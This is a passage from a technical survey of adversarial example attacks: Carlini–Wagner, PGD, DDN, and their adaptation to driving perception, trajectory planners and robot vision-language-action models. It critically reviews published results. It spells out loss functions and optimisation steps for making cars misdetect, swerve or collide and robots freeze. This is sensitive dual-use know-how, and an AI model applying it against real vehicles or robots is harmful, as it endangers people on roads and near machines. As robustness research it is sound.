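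Z holds the network's raw scores (logits), and f measures how far the target label is behind the highest-scoring other label. Suppose the logit is 9 for "stop sign" and 4 for "yield sign", the target. Then f is 5, and it falls to 0 as the two scores become equal. With the confidence parameter κ set to 0, f cannot fall any further, so past the boundary only the first term matters, and minimizing it shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 10, f can keep falling until "yield sign" leads by 10.

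Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties on MNIST. With the usual classification loss, the average distortion for a random target was about a quarter larger than with the logit margin. They attribute this to the loss's uneven gradient, which averaged about 2⁻²⁰ near the original picture and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. The constant c must therefore be very large for the search to leave the original picture, and is then around a million times too large when the search reaches the boundary. The logit margin changes at a much steadier rate, so a single value of c can work throughout the search.

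### Valid pixels and the search for c

The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. It does this by searching over a new variable w, which can take any value, and computing the pixels from it:

$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. A pixel value of 0.9 corresponds to a w of about 1.1, and increasing w to 3 raises the pixel value only to 0.998.

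Clipping the pixels after each step, as PGD does, can disrupt optimisers with momentum, because their record of earlier steps doesn't include the changes made by clipping. Putting the clipping inside the objective can leave a pixel stuck beyond its limit, because the gradient there is zero. The substitution avoids both problems, but it isn't what makes the attack strong. In Carlini and Wagner's own comparison, clipping after each step gave equally small perturbations when they used the logit margin.

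The choice of c matters more. If c is too small, the attack keeps the perturbation small but never changes the label. If c is too large, the attack changes the label with a larger perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely worked, while values above 1 always worked but gave larger perturbations. The attack therefore chooses c by binary search, raising it after a failure, lowering it after a success, and keeping the smallest successful perturbation. In their tests, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per picture and ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each.

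An attacker has to repeat this search for each image because the best c varies so much. Rony and colleagues found that it ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ for different MNIST digits, a factor of about 65,000.

### The L∞ and L0 versions

The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change to any pixel, so its gradient is zero for all the other changes. If two pixels have changed by almost the same amount, reducing one change can let the other grow, and the search swings back and forth between them. The L∞ version of the attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes are below it.

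The L0 version runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributes least to the attack, and fixes that pixel at its original value. It repeats this until the L2 attack fails. On ImageNet images of 89,401 pixels, it changed an average of 48 pixels to cause any misclassification and 410 to force a randomly chosen label.

The L∞ perturbations can be so small that rounding matters. Carlini and Wagner write that they could force any label on an ImageNet picture by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is one step out of 255. Their average perturbations, though, were 0.004, or about one step, to cause any error and 0.01, or between two and three steps, to force the least likely label. Someone who alters stored 8-bit frames has to round the result to whole steps, which can undo a perturbation that only just crosses the decision boundary. The attack repairs such cases by adjusting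 one pixel at a time. An attacker who writes directly to the decimal numbers entering the network doesn't have to round.

### How the attack broke defensive distillation

The Carlini–Wagner attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues proposed in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They reported that the defence cut the success rate of an earlier attack on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%.

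The defence changes the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities, by dividing the logits by a temperature T:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{Z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{Z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature T makes the probabilities more even. Engineers train one network at a high temperature, then train a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's probabilities instead of the plain labels. They use the second network with T set back to 1.

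During training, the second network learns larger logits to make up for the division by T. When the division is removed after training, those logits make the network extremely confident. With T = 100, the absolute values of the logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. If the correct label's logit is 200 higher than any other, each other label has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss then vanishes too, so the defence is another case of gradient masking.

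Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first defeated defensive distillation by modifying an existing attack. They shrank the logits before the softmax and made two other minor changes. The modified attack forced a chosen label on 96.4% of MNIST digits while changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's new attack works on the logits and so bypasses the softmax. It succeeded on every picture they tried against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, in all three norms. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection. This slightly understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the average L2 perturbation for a random target rose from 0.33 to 0.60. But a perturbation of length 0.60, spread evenly over such a picture, changes each colour value by less than 3 steps out of 255. On MNIST, the distillation temperature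 had almost no correlation with the size of the perturbation needed.

Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients, by computing adversarial examples on an ordinary network and passing them to the distilled one. With κ = 0, an example lies just past the first network's boundary, and a second network with a slightly different boundary may still classify it correctly. A larger κ pushes the example further past the boundary, which makes it more likely to fool the second network but requires a larger perturbation. Between two ordinary MNIST networks trained on separate halves of the data, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at κ = 20. Against the distilled network, it reached 100% only at κ = 40.

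### What the search costs

Rony and colleagues timed several attacks on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, accepting any wrong label. They also tested their own attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), which does without c:

| Attack | Gradients per picture | Success | Average L2 norm | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 9 × 10,000 steps | 21,309 | 100% | 0.47 | 128 |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 100 steps, fixed c | 48 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.29 |
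| DeepFool | 41 | 98.5% | 0.38 | – |
| DDN, 100 steps | 100 | 99.6% | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 100% | 0.36 | 5.9 |

At 30 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. The graphics card in this test needed about 6 milliseconds per gradient, so an attacker could compute about five gradients before the next frame, enough for FGSM or a very short run of PGD. During one full Carlini–Wagner search, the camera would deliver about 3,800 frames. The card dates from 2017, but a newer one would have to be thousands of times faster to keep up. The test also processed pictures in batches of 50, which is more efficient than processing them one by one as they arrive.

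The full search therefore suits work done in advance. A developer can run it overnight on recorded frames to measure how little each one must change to cause an error. If the network outputs a steering angle instead of a label, the developer first has to decide how large a change in angle counts as an error.

The ranking in the table also depends on who runs the test. On the same ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner reported an average perturbation of 0.32 for their attack and 0.91 for DeepFool. For each picture, they tried 100 target labels and kept the closest result. They also wrote their own version of DeepFool, while Rony and colleagues used one from a public library.

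### Newer minimum-norm attacks

DDN uses the gradient only to choose the perturbation's direction and sets its length separately. After each step, it shortens the perturbation by 5% if the network is already wrong and lengthens it by 5% otherwise. This brings the perturbed image close to the decision boundary in a single run, so the attack doesn't have to be repeated for each value of c.

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of gradient-based attacks, allowing each 2,000 forward and backward passes per picture. It scored each attack by how close its perturbations were in size to the smallest that any of the attacks found. DDN came first for L2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The Carlini–Wagner attack was not among the top five for L2 on either, and its L∞ version was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, scoring 62.5% when the best attack scored 97.6%. The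 limit on passes was a large handicap for the attack, since most versions run 10,000 steps for each value of c by default. Its logit-margin loss is still one of the three losses that most attacks use.

Fixed-budget attacks also did well in this comparison. Auto-PGD, rerun with different budgets to find the smallest that worked, tied with DDN for L2 on CIFAR-10, and its targeted form came first for L∞ on both collections. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) later built a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD that adjusts its budget as it runs. They combined it with six newer minimum-norm attacks and left out the Carlini–Wagner attack.

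Minimum distances also give a network's robust accuracy at every budget, while a test at one budget gives it only at that budget. If four correctly classified pictures have minimum distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, the network's robust accuracy is 75% with a budget of 0.2 and 25% with a budget of 0.5. The ranking of networks can change with the budget. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. At the standard L2 budget of 0.5, one network led another by 71.1% to 58.9%, but at larger budgets their order reversed.

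AutoAttack is still hard to beat for L∞ tests at a single standard budget. Scionis and colleagues tested their combination on 13 networks they had not used to design it. It matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 at the standard L2 budgets, but on only five at the standard L∞ budgets. The average difference in L∞ was small, at 0.2 percentage points.

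## Aiming the attack at detectors, steering networks and driving planners

Researchers designed FGSM, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack for classifiers, but the same methods work on any network whose output changes smoothly with its input. The attacker only has to replace the classification loss with a function J that rises as the output gets closer to the attacker's goal. A PGD step then becomes

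$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(F(x^{t})))\right)$$

where Π stands for PGD's two clipping steps. If F is a steering network and positive angles mean right, J can simply be the steering angle, and every step then turns the car further to the right.

### Losses for detection, segmentation and depth

An object detector outputs many candidate boxes. Each has a position, a size, a probability for every class and a confidence that it contains an object, and the software discards boxes with low confidence. An attacker can hide a car by lowering the confidence of the boxes around it, invent a car by raising the confidence of a box on empty road, or relabel a car by changing the class probabilities. Hiding a car is often harder, because several boxes usually overlap it and the detector still reports the car if any one of them keeps a high enough confidence.

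Sobh, Hamed and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multi-task Visual Perception for Autonomous Driving*, attacked a network that performs four tasks on pictures from a car's fisheye cameras. Besides detecting objects, it estimates the distance to each pixel, labels each pixel as road, vehicle and so on (segmentation), and marks which pixels belong to moving objects. Most of the losses below come from their study:

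| Task | What the attacker optimises | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Confidence of a box, up or down | An invented or missing object |
| Detection | Probability of a chosen class | A wrong label |
| Segmentation | Classification loss at each pixel, towards "void" | Road or vehicles disappear |
| Depth | Squared error, towards a larger distance | Near objects seem far away |
| Motion | Classification loss at each pixel, towards "static" | Moving objects seem parked |
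| Steering | Squared difference from the correct angle | The car turns too much or too little |

The four tasks share an encoder, the part of the network that turns the picture into features, and each task has its own decoder that reads those features. A perturbation aimed at one task can therefore disturb the others. To measure this, Sobh and colleagues took 100 test pictures and ran a white-box attack of 50 small gradient steps against one task at a time. They gave no norm budget and no threshold for success, and reported the change in each task's usual score:

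| Attack | Depth error | Segmentation | Motion | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth: any error | 0.126 | −14% | −3% | −13% |
| Depth: near becomes far | 0.288 | −40% | −4% | −39% |
| Segmentation: any error | 0.032 | −87% | −5% | −38% |
| Segmentation: erase vehicles or road | 0.017 | −32% | −4% | −21% |
| Motion: any error | 0.018 | −11% | −26% | −19% |
| Motion: moving becomes static | 0.010 | −2% | −15% | −7% |
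| Detection: any error | 0.012 | −5% | −2% | −40% |
| Detection: raise or lower confidence | 0.018 | −15% | −3% | −72% |

Attacking the depth estimates to make near objects seem far harmed the detector almost as much as an untargeted attack on the detector, but attacks on detection barely changed the depth estimates. The motion task suffered least from attacks on other tasks. Sobh and colleagues explain that the motion decoder compares two frames, and they had altered only one.

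For depth and detection, the targeted attacks did more damage than the untargeted ones. This suggests, by a check that Gilmer and colleagues proposed, that the untargeted attacks were weaker than they could have been. For depth, the loss function may be part of the reason. The untargeted attack tries to increase the squared difference between the new output and the original, but the two are identical at the start, so the gradient is zero. A random starting point, as in PGD, avoids this problem.

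### Bird's-eye-view models

Many newer systems merge the images from all the car's cameras into one bird's-eye-view map of the surroundings. A planner can use this map directly, so if the map shows a vehicle in the wrong place on the road or leaves it out, the planner works from that error.

In *RESBev*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested the three classic attacks on models of this kind while developing a defence. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true vehicles overlap divided by the total area that either covers. If the predicted and true vehicles each cover ten squares of the map and share five, the IoU is 5/15, or 33%.

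Their FGSM loss combines a yes-or-no classification loss for each square with a term that directly lowers the IoU. The PGD version adds a term that rewards vehicles on empty ground, so it hides real vehicles and invents false ones at the same time. The Carlini–Wagner version looks for a small perturbation that pushes the IoU below a target based on the unattacked result. They applied the attacks to recorded pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset with six cameras per car, and averaged the results over three strengths:

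| Vehicle IoU | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | 33.0% | 10.3% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7% | 13.2% | 11.9% | 11.4% |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8% | 9.9% | 7.7% | 6.0% |
| BEVFormer | 46.7% | 21.5% | 18.7% | 17.6% |

FGSM and PGD had L∞ budgets of 1, 2 and 4 out of 255. The Carlini–Wagner attack could change each value by up to 4, 8 or 16, so its slightly better results don't show that it is the stronger method. Lift-Splat-Shoot is fragile in general, since brightening the pictures by factors of 1.3 to 2.2 cut its IoU to 9.8%, nearly as low as PGD did. BEVFormer's IoU was 25.7% with brightening and lower with PGD, although the PGD changes were far smaller.

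Zhuo and colleagues also tested object detection, scoring models out of 100 on how accurately they found objects and estimated their position, size and movement. PGD lowered BEVFormer's score from 51.8 to 28.2. It lowered the score of BEVFusion, which also uses lidar, from 70.9 to 51.1. The attack changed only the camera images, so the lidar data probably limited the damage.

An attacker can also make a model misplace a car that it still detects. Xie, Cardenas and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Identifying and Patching Vulnerabilities of Camera-LiDAR Based Autonomous Driving Systems*, define a loss for this that sums the absolute errors in an object's location, orientation and velocity. They adapted bounded-noise attacks such as PGD to bird's-eye-view models, but their reported results come from patches, which are areas on each object where the attacker may change the pixels without limit.

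On images from the driving simulator CARLA, patches lowered the mean average precision of the detector BEVDet from 0.22 to 0.00 for cars and from 0.14 to 0.00 for pedestrians. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed objects and false alarms, so BEVDet performed poorly even before the attack. A later version, BEVDet4D, also uses features from the previous frame. It still scored 0.15 for cars when Xie and colleagues attacked only the last frame of each sequence, but 0.00 when they attacked every frame. As with the motion task, an attacker has to alter successive frames to defeat a network that uses earlier ones.

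### Steering direction and steering angle

Steering networks compute a command directly from a picture, without the map. In *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues (2019) adapted the Carlini–Wagner attack to these networks in two ways. They assumed an attacker who controls one of the car's internal computers, can alter the camera's pictures and knows the whole network. They used 33,608 pictures from a car's centre camera, each with the steering angle at that moment, from a public competition run by the online school Udacity. They cropped the pictures and shrank them to 128 by 128 pixels.

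In the first version, the network chose only between left, straight and right, with angles beyond 3.75 degrees counting as a turn. This is ordinary classification, so the logit-margin loss needed no change. The two trained networks, one based on a competition entry called Epoch and the other on a design from the chip maker NVIDIA, were correct on 90% and 86% of pictures, respectively. For each of 300 pictures, the attack tried to force each of the other two directions, and it succeeded if the network chose the intended one.

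Every attempt succeeded when the size of the perturbation was not limited. On the Epoch network, an L2 norm of 0.82 was enough for all 600 attempts. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the picture's 49,152 numbers, changes each by about one step out of 255. An attack took about five seconds per picture on Epoch and 25 on the other network.

Fooling the NVIDIA network took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 121.01, and Chernikova and colleagues suggest that the network's greater complexity made it more robust. But this figure may be for pixel values from 0 to 255, not from 0 to 1 as the paper states. On the 0 to 1 scale, a completely black picture and a completely white one are only 222 apart, so a perturbation of 121 would be glaring, yet the paper describes the altered pictures as very similar to the originals, only darker. If the values do run from 0 to 255, the norm is equivalent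 to about 0.47 on the 0 to 1 scale, and the NVIDIA network was the easier one to fool.

In the second version, the Epoch network predicted the angle itself, and the attack solved

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2 - c\,\big(F(x+\delta) - y\big)^2$$

where y is the correct angle. Unlike a label, an angle has no boundary to cross, so the error can keep growing. The constant c therefore decides how much perturbation a larger error is worth. Chernikova and colleagues set it to 100 as a reasonable compromise, so this experiment had neither a fixed budget nor a threshold for success.

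Attacks on 100 pictures increased the squared error by a median factor of 2.4. The factor was more than 20 for a tenth of the pictures, and the largest was 69. The perturbations were tiny, with an L2 norm below 0.57 for 90% of the pictures.

Those factors exaggerate the change in steering angle because they compare squared errors. A factor of 69 in squared error is a factor of about 8 in degrees. The paper divides all angles by 25, and on that scale the largest squared error rose from 0.002 to 0.014, or from about 1.1 to 3 degrees. The network's mean squared error in normal use was 0.03, or about 4.3 degrees. The network apparently handled the attacked pictures unusually well before the attack, and afterward it did no worse on them than it usually did on others. One example in the paper has a higher squared error, 0.05 or about 5.6 degrees, so the published figures don't quite agree.

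A small steering error can still matter if it persists in the same direction, but this attack was tested on separate pictures, and the predictions did not control a vehicle. *UniAda* (2026) instead defines the regression attack as finding the largest change in the prediction within a fixed perturbation budget, which makes results easier to compare. It also attacks steering and acceleration together, using a universal perturbation, which is one fixed pattern added to many pictures.

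### Planners that choose among trajectories

Recent driving networks often output a whole trajectory, a list of positions for the car over the next few seconds. Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four such planners in *Off the Rails*. All four turn the camera pictures into bird's-eye-view features, use these to score candidate trajectories, and choose the highest-scoring one. None then uses ordinary geometry to check whether the chosen trajectory would hit something.

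DiffusionDrive refines 20 typical trajectories in two steps, then scores them. The other three, from the GTRS family, use much larger sets. GTRS-DP scores 4,096 trajectories by how closely they resemble human driving. GTRS-Aug uses 8,192 and GTRS-Dense 16,384, and both also predict collisions, departures from the road and other dangers for each trajectory.

Choosing the highest score blocks the gradient, just as rounding does. For the attack, Bouzidi and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average of all the candidates:

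$$\hat\tau = \sum_v \mathrm{softmax}(\beta \ell)_v \, \tau^{(v)}$$

Here τ⁽ᵛ⁾ is a candidate trajectory, ℓ holds the scores, and β sets how strongly the average favours the highest score. Suppose one candidate stays in its lane with a score of 2, and another ends 3 metres to the left with a score of 1. With β = 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and the average trajectory ends 0.81 metres to the left. The attacker can increase that distance smoothly by raising the second score and lowering the first. The planner itself uses only the highest-scoring candidate, so its planned endpoint doesn't move until the second score overtakes the first, and then it jumps 3 metres.

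The attack, called DERAIL, uses PGD to increase a weighted sum of three terms. For a trajectory with forward positions xₜ, sideways positions yₜ and distances Δₜ between successive points, they are

$$J_{\text{forward}} = \tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_t x_t - \gamma \sum_t |y_t|$$

$$J_{\text{sideways}} = \tfrac{1}{T}\textstyle\sum_t |y_t| + \mu \max_t |y_t|$$

$$J_{\text{brake}} = -\tfrac{1}{T-1}\textstyle\sum_t \Delta_t + \lambda \sum_t (\Delta_t - \Delta_{t-1})^2$$

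The first term rewards driving fast and straight ahead, the second leaving the lane, and the third slow progress with abrupt changes of speed. None of them requires the correct trajectory or the positions of other road users. The terms also partly counteract one another. Removing the braking term raised the collision rate for three of the four planners, and their overall driving scores fell or stayed the same, although the paper describes the full loss as the most damaging combination. Without the forward term, the collision rate fell with every planner, from 49% to 18% for GTRS-Dense.

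### Results on NAVSIM

Bouzidi and colleagues tested the planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recordings of real driving in Singapore and several American cities. For each scene, the planner receives the recorded pictures and proposes a trajectory. A simple vehicle model follows the trajectory through the recorded traffic, and the benchmark scores the result from 0 to 1. The score is zero if the car is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area.

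The planner's outputs move the simulated car but don't change the pictures the planner receives next, so this is not a closed-loop test. *ReasonBreak* (2026) runs closed-loop tests, but it corrupts the text input of driving models, not their pictures.

The digital attack altered only the front camera's picture, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and 20 steps of 2/255. Computing a new perturbation for each scene took one to two seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The planners crop the camera pictures, join them into a panorama and shrink it. The attack computed its gradients through all of these operations, so the perturbation worked when added to the original picture of 900 by 1,600 pixels.

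They also tested patches pasted onto a vehicle 5 to 10 metres ahead. Each patch was half as wide and half as high as the box around the vehicle, and its colours had no limit. A single patch had to serve for a whole recording. The patch tests left out scenes without a suitable vehicle, which is why their starting values differ:

| Planner | Score, noise | Collisions, noise | Score, patch | Collisions, patch |
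|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.91 → 0.37 | 1.0% → 38.4% | 0.91 → 0.79 | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 0.78 → 0.16 | 11.3% → 50.7% | 0.80 → 0.78 | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 0.83 → 0.22 | 9.5% → 45.0% | 0.93 → 0.86 | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.83 → 0.50 | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.91 → 0.88 | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The paper's main result for noise is an attack success rate of 100% on every planner, but it counts any drop in the driving score as a success, which is a very weak criterion. By the same measure, patches with random textures succeeded in 42% to 55% of cases, though they hardly changed the average score. All the noise percentages are also multiples of one seventieth, which suggests that they are shares of whole recordings, not of individual scenes. The collision rates are a much better measure of the attack's effect.

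The same experiment shows how much the loss matters. Bouzidi and colleagues also ran PGD with the same budget but different losses. Maximising the planner's own training loss lowered the driving score by 16% to 46%, while DERAIL lowered it by 40% to 80%. Pushing the encoder's features as far as possible from their original values had no effect on DiffusionDrive's average score. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used a similar feature loss to cause wrong driving commands, but in different models and with physical camouflage instead of pixel noise.

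To find out why the generic goals did worse, Bouzidi and colleagues compared the direction of each attack's gradient with that of a loss designed to cause collisions. DERAIL averaged 0.35 and 0.50 on two recordings, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. DP-Attacker, an existing attack that maximises the planner's training loss, averaged about zero. It changed the features a great deal, but mostly in ways unrelated to hitting another car.

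The paper also offers a mathematical explanation, based on how far a perturbation can move the scores. If each score can move by at most s, a dangerous trajectory can overtake a safe one only if the safe one leads by less than 2s. A lead that small doesn't guarantee a switch, though the paper says it does, because the perturbation that moves one score most may not move the other in the opposite direction. The measured collision rates are better evidence that the leads are small.

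A larger budget strengthened the attack only up to a point. In a smaller test on GTRS-Aug, the collision rate was 11% without an attack, 30% with a budget of 2/255, 51% with 8/255 and 54% with 16/255 or more. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise found little gain beyond its default budget. Attacking a side camera instead of the front one lowered the scores of the GTRS planners by only 7% to 19%, but DiffusionDrive still lost about half of its score.

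### Why patches did less damage than noise

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the weaker patch results to the use of one patch for many different frames, but another of their experiments suggests that this is only a small part of the reason. A single noise pattern, computed in advance and added to every frame, still lowered the planners' scores by 28% to 76%, compared with 3% to 13% for the patches. On GTRS-DP, it lowered the score slightly more than noise computed for each frame. The area covered probably matters more than the reuse, because noise can alter everything the front camera sees, including the road edges and lane markings, while a patch alters part of one vehicle.

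The paper also calls GTRS-Aug the planner most resistant to patches, though not to noise, and credits augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the pictures so that the network learns to ignore such changes. But this finding rests on a single recording. The collision rates there are all multiples of one twelfth, so the recording probably contributed only 12 scenes, with the patch raising GTRS-Aug's collisions from two to three. Across all the recordings, patches cut GTRS-Aug's score by 7%, more than twice the loss for GTRS-DP or GTRS-Dense.

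## Attacks on robot arms, drones and other robots

Many robot arms now use networks that, like the driving planners, turn camera pictures directly into planned movements. These vision-language-action (VLA) models also take a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and process it again with each new picture. Researchers who attack these models mostly use patches, because an attacker could print one as a sticker. But they usually test the patches digitally, by pasting them into a simulated robot's camera pictures.

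### From pixels to movements

The most common target is OpenVLA, a model whose weights anyone can download. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe its stages in *When Robots Obey the Patch*. A vision encoder turns the picture into features, and a projector converts the features into the form a language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the picture and the instruction together and outputs an action.

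Each action consists of seven numbers, as Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. Three move the gripper along the x, y and z axes, three rotate it, and one opens or closes it. OpenVLA divides the range of each movement into 256 bins and chooses a bin the way a language model chooses its next word, so predicting a movement is a series of classification problems.

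π0, from the company Physical Intelligence, uses a method called flow matching, which needs no bins. According to Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, it produces a short sequence of actions, A, by starting from random noise and correcting it in ten steps:

$$A_{k+1} = A_k + \tfrac{1}{10}\, v(A_k, o), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 9$$

Here o contains the camera pictures, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The network v estimates the direction from the current numbers to the right action. If one number starts at −0.5 and should end at 0.3, v should ideally output 0.8 throughout, and each step adds 0.08.

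### Choosing what goes wrong

An attacker may simply want the task to fail. Against OpenVLA, the obvious method is to raise the classification loss until the model chooses a wrong bin. But neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007, so a switch to the next one hardly changes the movement. Wang and colleagues therefore designed a loss that takes distance into account. For each of the numbers under attack, the attacker minimises

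$$\Big(\sum_{b=1}^{256} p_b \,\tfrac{b}{256} \;-\; y_{\text{far}}\Big)^2$$

where p_b is the probability of bin b for the patched picture, and y_far is the end of the range farther from the correct action. If the correct bin is 200, the far end is bin 1. The loss is 0.60 when the model is certain of bin 200, still 0.60 for bin 199, and 0.15 for bin 100, so the attack gains almost nothing from a neighbouring bin. They call this the Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack, or UADA.

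To force a chosen movement, the attacker goes back to the ordinary classification loss and makes the bin for that movement the target, as in targeted PGD. The target in this case was no movement along a given axis. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) sets the much harder goal of making the robot complete a different task from the one in the instruction. The attacker, who has white-box access, computes one perturbation by trying it in closed-loop runs, then applies it unchanged to every image.

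For π0, Tae and Lee maximise the change in the very first correction:

$$J(\delta) = \| v(z, o') - v(z, o) \|_2^2$$

Here z is the starting noise and o′ is the input with a patch pasted into the picture from the wrist camera. Using only one of the ten steps takes about a tenth of the computation per gradient and makes the attack stronger. With one step in the loss, 99.8% of solvable tasks failed, compared with 77.5% with the first three steps, because the gradients for different steps partly cancel.

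Tae and Lee attribute the attack's success to early errors that grow during the later steps. When they used the patched picture for only one early step, the deviation first shrank, then grew about threefold. But in the actual attack, the patch stays in the picture for all ten steps, so this growth may explain only part of the attack's success. *FlowHijack* (2026) corrupts the same process through a backdoor.

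Another option is the training loss of flow-matching models, which measures how far the actions are from expert demonstrations. *RobustVLA* (2025) calls it a reliable indicator of robustness, but it seems only weakly related to task success. When this loss under attack fell by about two thirds, task success rose only from 44.5% to 53.3%.

### Pasted patches on a simulated arm

These losses require gradients through the parts of the model that choose the action. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA), from *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025), needs only the encoders. It pushes the image's features away from their original values and changes how closely they match the instruction's features.

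All three groups ran closed-loop tests of their patches in LIBERO, a simulator with four groups of ten tasks for a robot arm. The table gives average task success:

| Attack | Model | Pasted patch | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UADA | OpenVLA | Main camera | 76.5% | 0% |
| EDPA | OpenVLA | Main camera | 74.7% | 0% |
| EDPA | OpenVLA-OFT | Main and wrist cameras | 97.2% | 35.2% |
| EDPA | π0 | Main and wrist cameras | 85.4% | 53.9% |
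| DRIFT | π0 | Wrist camera | 95.0% | Under 1% |
| DRIFT | π0.5 | Wrist camera | 97.3% | Under 1% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA, and π0.5 is the successor to π0. The EDPA patches covered about 5% of each picture. DRIFT's patches covered 2% for π0 and 8% for π0.5.

Part of the damage comes from having any strange object in view. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, a patch of random noise lowered OpenVLA's success rate from 74.7% to 53.3%. The specialised loss is also not always needed for a high failure rate. In the main simulated test of Wang and colleagues, the ordinary classification loss caused up to 99.8% of runs to fail. UADA did better when they computed the patch on a version of OpenVLA trained with recordings of real robots. On LIBERO's Object tasks, the UADA patch then caused 98.8% of runs to fail, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary loss.

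π0 looks fairly robust under EDPA but almost helpless under DRIFT. As with image classifiers, a model that withstands one attack may just have faced the wrong one. Under DRIFT, the robot closed its gripper within the first seven control steps in all five runs that Tae and Lee examined, while the unattacked robot waited until about step 46. The arm kept moving but on average came no closer than 18.6 cm to the object. The attack also had a sharp threshold. When Tae and Lee limited how far the patch could differ from its starting image, at most 8.2% of solvable tasks failed with a budget of 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale, but 97% failed with 0.1.

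Patches from both UADA and EDPA often look like parts of a robot arm. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders have overfitted to arms, which appear in nearly every training picture. As a defence, they retrained OpenVLA's encoder to produce nearly the same features for a patched picture as the original encoder produced for the clean one. The success rate under EDPA rose from 0% to 34%, while the rate without an attack fell by only about 1.5 percentage points. Under UADA, whose patches were not used in the retraining, the success rate reached only 22%. On the longest tasks, the robot still failed in 91% of runs under EDPA.

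### Freezing the robot

Faint noise over the whole picture can stop a robot. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used PGD with a perturbation limit of 4/255 to make models output the token that ends a sequence of actions or, in OpenVLA's case, means "do nothing". The attacker knows the model's weights but not which instruction the user will give.

The attack therefore optimises one picture against 20 instructions at once. Between steps it swaps words in them for synonyms that make freezing less likely, such as "weighing machine" for "scale", so the picture has to work against harder wording. The attack success rate is the share of altered LIBERO pictures that made the model freeze under the original instruction:

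| Model | Random noise | PGD, one instruction | PGD, 20 instructions | FreezeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 0.0% | 20.1% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| OpenVLA | 8.3% | 17.0% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| π0 | 0.0% | 2.5% | 49.1% | 59.8% |

Using many instructions accounts for most of the improvement, while the synonyms add a few points, or about eleven for π0. The π0 result presumably applies to a version that outputs tokens, since flow matching has no end token to force. On SpatialVLA, a perturbation budget of 1/255 had almost no effect, while 8/255 froze the model on more than 95% of pictures.

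Wang and colleagues argue that freezing is unusually persistent because a frozen robot keeps receiving nearly the same picture, whereas a wrong movement changes the camera's view and can spoil the perturbation. They tested individual pictures and did not measure whether a robot stayed frozen through a task. A physical experiment in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) supports the idea, although it used a different kind of perturbation, a printed patch. The patch drove a Franka arm to a chosen position and held it there. The arm resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch and returned to the chosen position when they put it back.

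### Attackers with a limited view, and real arms

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind UADA) considers an attacker who sees only the first 10 to 40 frames of the run they want to disrupt. The attack places a patch where the model's attention is strongest, on the part of the picture that carries most weight when the model processes the instruction. It then optimises the patch to shift attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the arm's path.

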